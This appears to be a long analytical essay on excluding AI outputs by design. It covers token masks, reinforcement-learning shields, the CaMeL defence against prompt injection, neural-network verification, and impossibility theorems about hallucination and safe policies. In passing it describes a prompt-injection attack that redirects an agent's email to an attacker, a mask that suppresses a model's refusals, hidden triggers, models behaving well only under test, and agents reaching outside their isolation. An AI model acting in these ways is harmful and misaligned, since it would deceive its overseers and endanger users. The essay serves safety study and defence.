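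A less visible drawback of masks is that they distort the probabilities of the outputs they allow. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and that only 1% of the continuations after A are valid, while all of those after B are. If we discarded invalid answers and tried again, 8% of the valid answers would start with A. A mask that works token by token allows A at the first step, leaves it at 90%, and then forces one of the rare valid continuations. It therefore raises the probability of a valid answer starting with A from 0.9% to 90%. On small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) reports total variation distances of 0.17 to 0.68 between the masked distribution and the one from discarding and retrying, for an 8-billion-parameter model.

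### What a JSON mask leaves in

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer complaints in JSON. Without a mask, 2% of its answers are invalid JSON and 0.1% contain an insult. A mask that allows only valid JSON eliminates the invalid answers, except those cut off by the length limit. The insult rate probably stays near 0.1%, since the model can still write any insult between quotation marks. The shop can also make the mask's grammar stricter.

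| The mask allows | It excludes | The model can still |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid JSON | Malformed output | Insult the customer in any text field |
| One field, "reply", containing text | Extra fields as well | Insult the customer in the reply |
| One field, "action", containing "refund", "escalate" or "close" | All free text as well | Refund a fraudster or close a fair complaint |

Only the last mask excludes insults, but in doing so it excludes every explanation and apology. It still allows wrong decisions, because whether a refund is wrong depends on facts about the customer that no grammar contains.

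A mask may make harm more likely. Suppose that a model, when asked for something dangerous, starts its reply with "Sorry" 99% of the time and with an opening brace 1% of the time. The JSON mask forbids "Sorry", so every reply starts with the brace. The model may still refuse inside a field, but the mask has removed the opening that safety training made most likely.

### Shields

A shield checks actions against a model of what they might lead to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, building on earlier work that attached such monitors to other systems. One of its examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A learned controller opens and closes the inflow valve to save energy, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres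 per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

Software turns these rules into a game in which the controller sets the valve and the environment chooses any flows within the limits. It then finds every state from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that lead to those states. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

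The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. In three seconds, up to 6 litres can flow in and possibly none will flow out, so a tank at 93 litres reaches at most 99, while one at 94 could reach 100. A tank at 94 litres is not yet overflowing, so a mask based only on the current level would allow the valve to open, even though this could make an overflow unavoidable.

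The shield may give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it may replace the learner's chosen action if that action is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with a policy that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields forbid an action only if it could lead to a violation under the model. The shield has to stay on after training. If it replaces unsafe actions without a penalty, training does not discourage the learner from choosing them.

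All this assumes that somebody knows the limits on the flows. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate the environment's transition probabilities from data, put a range around each estimate, and build a shield for the worst case within the ranges. The shield gives the agent a budget for the probability of a violation. With a budget of 1%, for instance, the agent may take an action that leads half the time to a state that needs a budget of 2% and half the time to one that needs none.

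The shield then guarantees that the violation probability stays within the budget if the ranges contain the true values, which they do with a stated confidence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee, and its proof also assumes that skewness and similar features of the true distribution are negligible. These shields apply to many more real environments than the original ones, but they make a violation unlikely rather than impossible.

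### Agents that read untrusted text

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in the emails or web pages that a language model agent reads. Training the agent to ignore such instructions makes it less likely to follow them. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, is meant to make it impossible for the hidden instructions to determine the agent's actions.

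CaMeL uses two language models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. It never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model extracts information from that text but has no access to tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and makes all the tool calls.

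Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The plan has three steps: read the channel, extract the address, and send the message. An attacker who posts "delete all files" in the channel can't cause a deletion, because no step of the plan deletes files. But if the attacker posts their own address as Bob's, the quarantined model may extract it, and the unchanged plan will then send the message to the attacker.

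To prevent this, the interpreter labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written by the developers checks the labels and allows or denies the call. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would block the attack, but it would also block the legitimate case, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. The user would then have to supply the address some other way.

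The AgentDojo benchmark tests whether agents can complete tasks while attackers try to inject instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminates nearly all of the benchmark's attacks and keeps task performance comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's security as substantially better than that of three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Such benchmark results measure how well CaMeL's policies cover the attacks tested. The guarantee that a call cannot happen comes from CaMeL's design, and it applies only to calls that a policy forbids.

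The design also assumes that the user's request, the system prompt and the output of certain tools are trustworthy, so the guarantee does not cover malicious text that a user pastes into the request. It also does not cover false statements in an email, because the quarantined model's summary can be correct and still mislead the reader without any tool call going wrong.

CaMeL checks each call when it happens, so a bad plan may run for a long time before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their software turns the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every possible path, to test rules about the order of events, such as never disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the privileged model, which can then repair the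 plan. The software assumes loops can run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans, but it won't miss a violation that depends on how many times a loop runs.

### Proofs about the network itself

Masks, shields and CaMeL all leave the network unchanged and restrict what its outputs can do. Formal verification tries to prove a property of the network's own outputs for every input in a region. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) defines a certificate as a proven upper bound on a chosen output quantity over the region. If the quantity is the logit of a forbidden token minus the logit of an allowed one, and the certificate is below zero, greedy decoding never picks the forbidden token for inputs in that region.

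Testing cannot prove an output impossible over a region of continuous inputs, because the region contains infinitely many points. Verifiers instead calculate bounds on the network's values layer by layer, but the final bounds can be too loose. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden units both compute x + 1, so each lies between 0 and 2. If the output is the first unit minus the second, it is always 0, but a verifier that treats the units separately can only bound it between −2 and 2. Splitting the input range in half tightens these bounds to −1 and 1, and further splits tighten them more. With 100 inputs, however, halving every range once creates 2^100 pieces.

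Better verifiers keep track of how the units depend on each other and cut only where it helps. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition that compares them. Each benchmark, a set of related problems, may take at most six hours in total on a single rented machine. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which reflects how little a proof is worth if it may be false. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. One competing tool has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

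Language models are far too large for these methods to verify in full. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that two standard approaches, SMT solvers (programs that search for an input that breaks a rule, or prove that none exists) and abstract interpretation, so far work only on small networks. It predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

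Ataei shows why the worst case of attention is difficult to compute exactly. An attention head compares the current token's vector, called the query, with those of earlier tokens. The computation is easy if the query is fixed, but if the query and the other tokens can all vary within ranges, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Ataei's certificates are typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of a leading method on the heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. Each certificate covers one head's output in one direction, for a region of small changes to the head's input vectors. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and other layers process their combined output. The regions are also much smaller than the set of prompts a user might type. Rewording a request can make a harmful reply far more likely, and the reworded request may lie well outside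 the region around the original.

### How an exclusion fails

A conclusion proved about a formal model can still be false in the real world. Suppose someone replaces the water tank's pump with one that delivers 3 litres per second. The shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds later another 9 litres have flowed in and the 100-litre tank has overflowed. The proof still holds, because the shield has to work only in environments that follow the model's rules. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to build the shield, the controller wins automatically if the environment breaks those rules.

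Blocking one output may leave another route to the same harm. A policy that stops an agent from emailing a client list to a stranger doesn't stop it from putting the list in a shared calendar, unless somebody wrote a policy for the calendar too. Even a narrow field can carry information. If the shop's mask allows a 20-digit order number next to the action, the model can choose from 10^20 numbers, enough to encode any eight characters of ordinary text. This matters only if the recipient decodes the number, so the model could leak a short password this way but could not easily insult a customer.

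The people who set up the mechanism sometimes leave a gap in it. In Huang and Ontañón's experiments, the mask covered only two of the eight parts of each action, so the agent could still choose invalid values for the other six. They left these out on purpose to keep the experiment simple, but an engineer could do the same by accident and believe the mask was complete. Reports from Anthropic in July 2026 and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in August 2026 described tests in which AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had reached outside systems.

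Like the unlikely outputs in earlier sections, these failures may not show up in an ordinary test. For example, a million uneventful hours with the old pump provide no evidence about the new one.

### Learned filters and proof-based gates

Developers often use a second neural network as a filter, for example to block harmful answers. In an unreviewed preprint, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that a learned filter has a limit that a proof-based gate doesn't. The paper considers a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own weights and a gate that accepts or rejects each change. The gate can be a classifier, which reduces the change to a few features and predicts whether it is safe, or a verifier, which accepts the change only if it can prove the change is safe.

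The main assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that any set of feature values with positive probability among safe changes also has positive probability among unsafe ones. If a classifier never accepts an unsafe change, the set of feature values it accepts has probability zero among unsafe changes. By the assumption, that set also has probability zero among safe changes, so the classifier accepts nothing.

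Scrivens calculates the best possible trade-off for a classifier that tolerates a few errors, when the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. If the classifier may accept 1% of unsafe changes, it can accept about 9% of safe ones. If it may accept one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 in a million for a verifier, which amounts to assuming that the verifier can prove half of the safe changes safe.

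The proposed verifier starts from weights already shown to be safe with a margin m. If a robot running on those weights always stays at least 10 centimetres from every obstacle, m is 10 centimetres. The verifier also needs a number L, the most that the behaviour can change per unit of change in the weights. If L is 2 centimetres per unit, any change to the weights smaller than m/L = 5 units is safe. The verifier accepts all of these changes and rejects all others.

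But the overlap assumption applies to the classifier's features, while the verifier uses all the weights. If the ball has a positive probability among safe changes and contains no unsafe ones, then safe and unsafe changes don't overlap in the space of weights. A classifier whose only feature is the distance from the original weights could learn to accept anything closer than 5 units, and it would then make the same decisions as the verifier, with no errors. The theorem therefore shows that no gate can separate changes using features that don't distinguish them, but it doesn't show that learning is inferior to proof.

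The number of accepted changes is also a poor measure of improvement, because the verifier can accept infinitely many changes while the weights never leave the ball around their starting point. To move the weights outside that ball, someone has to prove that new weights are safe and draw another ball around them. A companion paper tests such chains of balls.

Scrivens also tested the verifier on GPT-2, varying about 147,000 added parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity on ordinary text stayed below twice its original value, a criterion that has little to do with harmful behaviour. All 50 sampled changes inside the ball were safe. But L was estimated from 100 random directions and then multiplied by five as a safety margin, and an untested direction could have a larger effect. Scrivens therefore calls the zero error rate conditional. Without a proof that L is large enough,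 the 50 successes are only test results, and the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 6%.

The experiment also used a much smaller ball than the formula allows. With a margin m of 16.31 and an L of 0.168, the radius m/L is about 97, but the experiment capped it at 2.53. The successes therefore provide little evidence that the full ball is safe. For systems with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens reports limits on L derived by analysis instead of sampling, so the zero for those systems doesn't depend on an estimate of L.

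A learned filter may well have an error rate of zero on some region. A valid proof can establish this for every point in the region, which no finite number of tests can do. However, the proof is only as good as the number L and the definition of safety it uses.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance from valves and tool calls to powerful AI systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, so a guaranteed safe system may still have some chance of causing harm,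 even according to the world model.

Advocates of making an output impossible by design argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence where a failure would be catastrophic. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a trigger in a model and make the trigger cryptographically hard to find. A million safe miles in a self-driving car are evidence about roads like those in the test, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. And a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

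Engineers in other fields no longer rely on trial and error. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The researchers think developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should likewise have to show that those systems are safe before releasing them.

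Critics reply that a bridge is much easier to model than the world in which a general AI system acts. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. For an agent that writes emails, this includes what the recipients do after reading them. The specification is also hard to write, because a rule against harming people needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general.

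They suggest that where a model is uncertain, it should overestimate what might happen, as the water tank's shield does when it assumes the maximum inflow and no outflow. But too much caution makes the system useless. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 30 litres per second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve when the tank held more than 9 litres, since 90 more could arrive in three seconds. If the maximum were 33 litres per second, 99 litres could arrive in that time and overflow a tank that held only 1 litre, so no shield could rule out both an overflow and a dry tank.

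Nobody knows a limit on an email's effects on its readers that is as useful as 2 litres per second. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out nearly every email, and one that left out the strange reactions would bring back the error that the proof was meant to exclude. The critics' objection is therefore strong for systems that act mainly by talking to people, but much weaker for a system whose only output is a valve setting or a payment below a fixed limit, because engineers can measure the relevant effects and check that they stay within the model.

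## Impossibility theorems and how often systems fail

Several theorems about AI prove that failure is possible, or that perfection is out of reach. A failure that we cannot exclude may happen half the time or once in a trillion uses, so these theorems don't prove that failure is common, though they are easily misread that way. For example, even if nobody can rule out every harmful email that an AI agent might write, the agent may write one very rarely.

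### A proof that every language model makes mistakes

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false or unfounded as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no design, training method or prompt can eliminate hallucination. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a program that gives an answer to any finite text. They assume that each question has exactly one correct answer, and count every other answer as a hallucination.

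Their proof is a diagonal argument, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. We list all the models and all the questions, then define the correct answer to question i as an answer that none of models 0 to i gives. In the invented example below, all answers are numbers, and the correct answer is one more than the highest answer those models give.

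| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Model 0 is wrong on every question, model 1 is wrong from question 1 onwards, model 2 from question 2 onwards, and so on. If the lists of models and questions both go on forever, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. The list of models can include each model at every stage of its training, so more training doesn't help.

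This construction takes the models' answers and then defines the truth to contradict them, whereas real facts, such as the capital of France, don't depend on what models output. Every model gets some possible set of truths wrong, but any computable set of truths has a program that gets all of it right, because some program computes it. The theorem therefore rules out a training procedure that would produce a perfect model whatever the truth was, but it does not show that any particular set of facts is one that no model can get entirely right.

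Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples. One task is to list every string of n characters drawn from a fixed set of two. There are 2^n such strings, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially with n must fail once n is large enough. For n = 40, the list has about a trillion entries, and hardly anyone asks for such a list.

They anticipate the objection that one guaranteed mistake per model "could be negligible", and answer it by proving that each model makes infinitely many. That doesn't show how often a user will meet one, and they acknowledge that their work offers little insight into probabilities. They still conclude that nobody should use language models automatically for safety-critical decisions without aids such as guardrails, databases or human control. This may be good advice, but the theorem is a weak reason for it, because the theorem applies equally to a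 model that errs once in a trillion questions.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reasonably takes the theorem to change the goal from eliminating hallucinations to reducing and managing them. A journalist's article drew a stronger conclusion from such results, that hallucinations "can't be stopped", according to Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

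### Infinitely many mistakes with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single set of acceptable answers on which every computable model errs infinitely often. But they deny that the theorem explains the mistakes users encounter, because an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability.

Suppose we number the questions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and users ask question i with probability (1/2)^(i+1). The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The questions from m onwards have a total probability of (1/2)^m. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and the rest wrongly makes infinitely many mistakes, but a user sees one only about once in a million questions. If it answers the first 30 correctly, the rate falls to about one in a billion.

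Conversely, a model that is wrong only on question 0 gives a wrong answer half the time. The number of inputs on which a model fails therefore doesn't determine its failure rate.

The infinite set of mistakes may not matter in practice. A model that accepts prompts only up to a fixed length has finitely many possible prompts, and a large enough table could hold a correct answer to each. The theorem would still hold if every mistake were on a longer prompt that the model would never accept.

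The main positive result is that, for any set of acceptable answers and any distribution of questions, enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as we like. The proof uses a deliberately crude learner, Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many shorter ones, so with enough data the learner stores nearly all the questions users are likely to ask.

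If Rote Memorizer returned "I don't know" instead of a blank, and we accepted that answer, it would never hallucinate as long as its stored answers were right, though it would be useless for new questions. This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument because, as Xu and colleagues note, a model that never answers never hallucinates.

### What the positive result assumes

The guarantee requires the training questions to be independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions. If users start asking about a law passed after training, it no longer applies. Every training answer must also be acceptable, although Suzuki and colleagues say the argument essentially still works if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable.

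To calculate in advance how much data is enough, a developer also needs to know something about the lengths of users' questions, such as a limit that at least 99% of them fall under. Without this knowledge, a sufficient amount of data still exists for each distribution of questions, but nobody can know it beforehand. For any learning method and any fixed amount of data, some combination of truths and questions then produces an error rate of at least 25% with a probability of at least one third.

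Suppose questions use only 26 letters and the space, and 99.5% of them have at most 20 characters. Getting the hallucination rate below 1% with 99% confidence then takes about 10^34 training examples, by the formula in the proof. A better learning algorithm doesn't avoid this problem, because in the worst case the number of examples needed also provably grows exponentially with question length.

They stress that real models don't need that much data, because natural language has patterns that a learner can use. This is surely right, since a model that has learned to add doesn't need to have seen every sum. But the theorem leaves those patterns out, so a developer can't use it to work out how often an existing model will hallucinate or how much more data would help.

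Suzuki and colleagues also compare hallucinations with errors in data compression. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem shows how far a file can be compressed if we accept a tiny chance of losing information, which engineers treat as negligible. The comparison supports the paper's point about infinite sets, but a lost file is often easy to replace, while the harm from a wrong answer about a drug dose may be hard to undo. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as negligible can depend on the application.

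They are right that the diagonal argument doesn't explain ordinary hallucinations. They conclude that where hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, including the amount of computation it needs. Data and algorithm cover nearly everything a developer could change, so this conclusion gives little guidance on what to fix.

We can learn something about how often a system fails from a theorem that bounds a rate. According to Xu and colleagues, Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on the hallucination rate of calibrated models, meaning models whose probabilities match how often things are true. The bound holds even with perfect training data. It is much more relevant to what users will see than a count of bad inputs, but only for calibrated models.

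### Why probability zero does not mean impossible

Every failure discussed so far in this dispute could have a positive probability. Other arguments involve a probability of exactly zero, which does not necessarily mean that an event is impossible.

Suppose a computer could pick a real number between 0 and 1 with perfect precision, and all values were equally likely. The probability that the number falls in an interval is the length of the interval. The value 0.5 lies inside intervals as short as we like, so its probability must be zero. The same is true of every other value, so whichever number the computer picks had probability zero of being picked.

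People can also choose a value that has probability zero under random sampling. If an idealised image generator starts from continuous noise, each exact noise pattern has probability zero, but an attacker who can set the noise directly can still choose a pattern that leads to a forbidden picture.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should ever give probability zero to something possible. The rule that only the impossible gets probability zero is called regularity. David Lewis defended it for the probabilities a person starts with. If someone starts by giving a claim probability zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however strong the later evidence is, so the person could never learn that the claim is true.

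If probabilities are ordinary real numbers, a continuous draw cannot satisfy regularity. Fewer than n separate outcomes can each have a probability above 1/n, because n of them would total more than 1. We can therefore list all the outcomes with positive probability by going through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the numbers between 0 and 1 are too numerous to list. Lewis's solution was to allow infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n.

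Timothy Williamson argues in *How Probable Is an Infinite Sequence of Heads?* (2007) that infinitesimals don't save the rule. Imagine tossing a fair coin once a second forever, and let p be the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss must land heads, which has probability 1/2, and so must all the later tosses. The later tosses form an infinite sequence just like the original, so their probability of all landing heads should also be p. Then p = p/2, and the only solution is zero, even if p is allowed to be infinitesimal, although an endless run of heads still seems possible.

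A defender of regularity can deny that the two sequences must have the same probability. Heads on every toss from the second onwards is a weaker condition than heads on every toss, so it could be twice as probable, with both probabilities infinitesimal. This answer is consistent, but it makes the probability of an endless run of heads depend on which toss it starts from, even though the tosses are otherwise alike.

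Alan Hájek, another critic of regularity, compares the dispute to an arms race. Defenders can add more numbers to give every possibility a positive probability, but critics can then describe a larger set of possibilities for which the new numbers are not enough.

In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014), Kenny Easwaran argues that we don't need infinitesimals to distinguish possible outcomes of probability zero from impossible ones. He calls it the "numerical fallacy" to assume that a mathematical model can represent a distinction only with different numbers. A probability model also includes a set of possible outcomes. If a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both 0.5 and 7 have probability zero, but only 0.5 is in that set. Easwaran adds that infinitesimals draw distinctions too fine for anyone's actual credences.

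Easwaran's proposal suits safety claims well, whoever is right about rational credence. An engineer who reports that an output has probability zero should also report whether it is outside the set of possible outputs. Under exact arithmetic, a language model's next token has probability zero only if it is impossible, because the vocabulary is finite. With continuous weights, inputs or robot actions, an outcome can have probability zero and still be possible.

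### The claim that safe policies have measure zero

The measure of a set generalizes length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A line or a finite set of points has measure zero in a plane. Yao (2025) claims in the preprint *The Alignment Trap* that safe policies have measure zero among all the weight settings of a neural network, and that training will therefore almost surely never find one.

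The proof of the first claim contains a mistake. The proof defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights, and counts a policy as robustly safe if the margin is at least ε. The mistake is the inference that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε, which is false if the margin starts above ε.

Suppose a heater switches off at w degrees and becomes dangerous at 100. Its margin is 100 − w. If we require a margin of at least 5 degrees, every setting up to 95 is safe, and these settings form an interval with positive length. At 95, the slightest increase makes the heater unsafe by this standard, but a setting of 90 can change by 5 degrees in either direction and remain safe.

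Another theorem in the preprint is meant to extend such results from perfect safety to policies with a small error rate. Its proof wrongly assumes that every policy with an error rate of at most, say, 1% also has an error rate below some smaller limit, when only the converse is true. Policies that fail once in a billion uses may fill a large volume even if perfect policies have measure zero.

An experiment in the preprint also conflicts with the claim. Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen safety threshold of 1%. If such policies had measure zero, a random sample would almost surely contain none. At the observed rate, someone who could recognise a safe policy would find one after about 270 draws on average.

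Even a correct proof that the safe policies have measure zero would not show that training misses them. A wall of zero thickness has no volume, but a person crossing the room can still walk into it. A path in three dimensions typically misses a set only if the set is thinner than a surface, as a wire is. The preprint's argument requires the safe policies to be thin in this stronger sense, which it assumes as an axiom.

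Training also differs from a random walk because its steps are chosen to reduce an error. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its training error is (a − 3)² + (b − 1)². The best setting is the single point (3, 1), which has measure zero in the plane. Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the error, and with a suitable step size it reaches that point in one step from any start. With a smaller step size, it gets as close as we like after enough steps.

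The preprint also counts functions. There are 2^1024 different yes-or-no functions of ten input bits, so if exactly one is safe, a random choice has about a 1 in 10^308 chance of finding it. A random choice is just as unlikely to find the one function that correctly reports whether a ten-bit number is above 500, yet the perceptron rule, a training method from the 1950s, is guaranteed to find that function from the 1,024 possible examples.

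Computers store each weight with a finite number of bits, so a network of a given size has only finitely many possible settings. Together, these settings have measure zero in the space of real-valued weights, whether or not the networks are safe. A defender of the argument could count stored settings instead, but would then get a possibly tiny fraction rather than a probability of zero.

A better argument for Yao starts from what training leaves undetermined. The preprint's summary emphasises safety rules that depend on circumstances missing from the training data. In the two-weight example, suppose the training error depends only on a. Gradient descent then moves a to 3 and leaves b at its random starting value. If safety requires b to be exactly 1, training will almost surely miss it, because a random draw is the right model for b in this case.

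This argument is sound for requirements that the training signal doesn't affect, but it gives a probability of zero only if a single exact value is safe. If every b between 0.9 and 1.1 is safe, the probability is positive and depends on how the weights are initialised. Someone would still have to estimate that probability for real safety requirements and training runs, which the preprint doesn't do.

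Yao also defends the focus on worst cases, arguing that a capable system with bad goals may search for situations in which its safeguards fail, so average performance in tests could be misleading. This is a serious reason to expect more failures than tests show, but it depends on the system's goals and how well it can search, not on the volume of the safe set.

According to another theorem in the preprint, checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This limits what assessors can prove, but a policy may be perfectly safe even if nobody can verify it.

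*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of such limits and concludes that those based on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. It also finds that some theorems are too specific or rely on implicit assumptions that limit their use. One family it covers, the "no free lunch" theorems, shows that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Real problems are not all equally likely, so some methods work better in practice. As with safe policies, the theorem gives the right expectation only if the distribution it assumes resembles the one we face.

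### The weights that the surjectivity results leave out

Jiang and Haghtalab also use measure-zero sets, but in the opposite direction. They infer that a trained model whose architecture is almost always surjective is exceedingly unlikely to be one of the exceptions. They reason that randomness from the optimiser, the data and other parts of training makes the final weights effectively a draw from a high-dimensional distribution.

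This requires the distribution to give probability zero to every set of measure zero, which randomness alone doesn't guarantee. In the first two-weight example, the starting point is random, but every run can end at (3, 1).

Their inference is still more convincing than Yao's, because there is no evident reason for training to produce their exceptions. One exception is an attention layer whose value matrix is not invertible, which requires the determinant, a certain combination of the matrix's entries, to be exactly zero. Ordinary training does not reward an exact zero, and almost any small change to the entries would remove it. The exceptions in Yao's argument are safe policies, which developers are trying to find.

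Engineers sometimes produce such exceptions deliberately. To save memory, they may replace a square matrix with the product of two thinner ones, and that product is never invertible. For that design, the theorem would need a new proof based on the weights of the thinner matrices.

The theorem about pre-layer normalisation, the most common design, holds for every setting of the weights, so it doesn't matter there whether training resembles a random draw. The exemption matters for results such as the one about Retention, the form of attention without softmax.

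The term "almost always surjective" also allows for a measure-zero set of missing outputs. Any finite list of exact outputs has measure zero, so the term could apply even if no input produced any of a million listed robot movements. This exception offers hardly any protection. Every region around a listed movement has positive volume, however small the region is, so the network must be able to produce other movements as close to the listed one as we like, and a drone that misses its intended path by a thousandth of a millimetre is just as dangerous.

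## Putting both kinds of claim into a risk assessment

Yao's argument about safe policies rests on a mistaken proof, and a proof that some output is impossible may contain a mistake too. An assessor therefore has to judge how likely a safety argument is to be wrong, as well as what it concludes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for doing this. Let X be the event that a catastrophe occurs, and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

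P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). It cannot fully account for its own errors, because doing so would require another argument, which might also be wrong.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The formula then gives a risk of just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

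If the report instead claims that the catastrophe is impossible, P(X | A) is zero and only the second term remains. With the same doubts about the argument, the total probability is still about one in a million. Replacing a probability of one in a billion with a proof of impossibility therefore barely lowers the estimated risk, unless the proof is also less likely to be flawed than the argument it replaces.

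### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to estimate P(not A) roughly. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted, but the rate estimated with a statistical model was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

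"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk assessment into three kinds. The calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. Or the underlying theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

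An AI system's barrier can fail in the same ways. A bug in a token mask is a mistake of calculation. The calculation for the water tank's shield was correct, but the model it used became inadequate when someone installed a stronger pump.

Longer arguments have more places where a mistake can occur. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

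The argument turned out to have a flaw, which two researchers noticed after RHIC had been running for five years. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but anyone who can ask the question must live on a planet that has survived. The researchers' corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a larger danger. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) may be small.

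*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that a black hole created by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. It argues that an estimate this small is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. The same objection applies to the tiny probabilities that softmax produces. A calculated probability of 10^−40 for some output may be correct for the stated weights, prompt and number format, but an assessor can hardly be that sure that the deployed system uses them.

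When P(X | A) is already close to zero, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the total risk, because almost any value of P(X | not A) is higher. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, such doubt could also lower the risk.

The remedy is a further argument that doesn't depend on the original one. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis included three such arguments. Several physical theories imply that small black holes decay at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they also lost their electric charge quickly, which is also unlikely. If they lasted and lost their charge, cosmic rays would have produced similar black holes that destroyed dense stars long ago, yet astronomers can see such stars. Each argument reduces the risk that remains if the previous ones are wrong.

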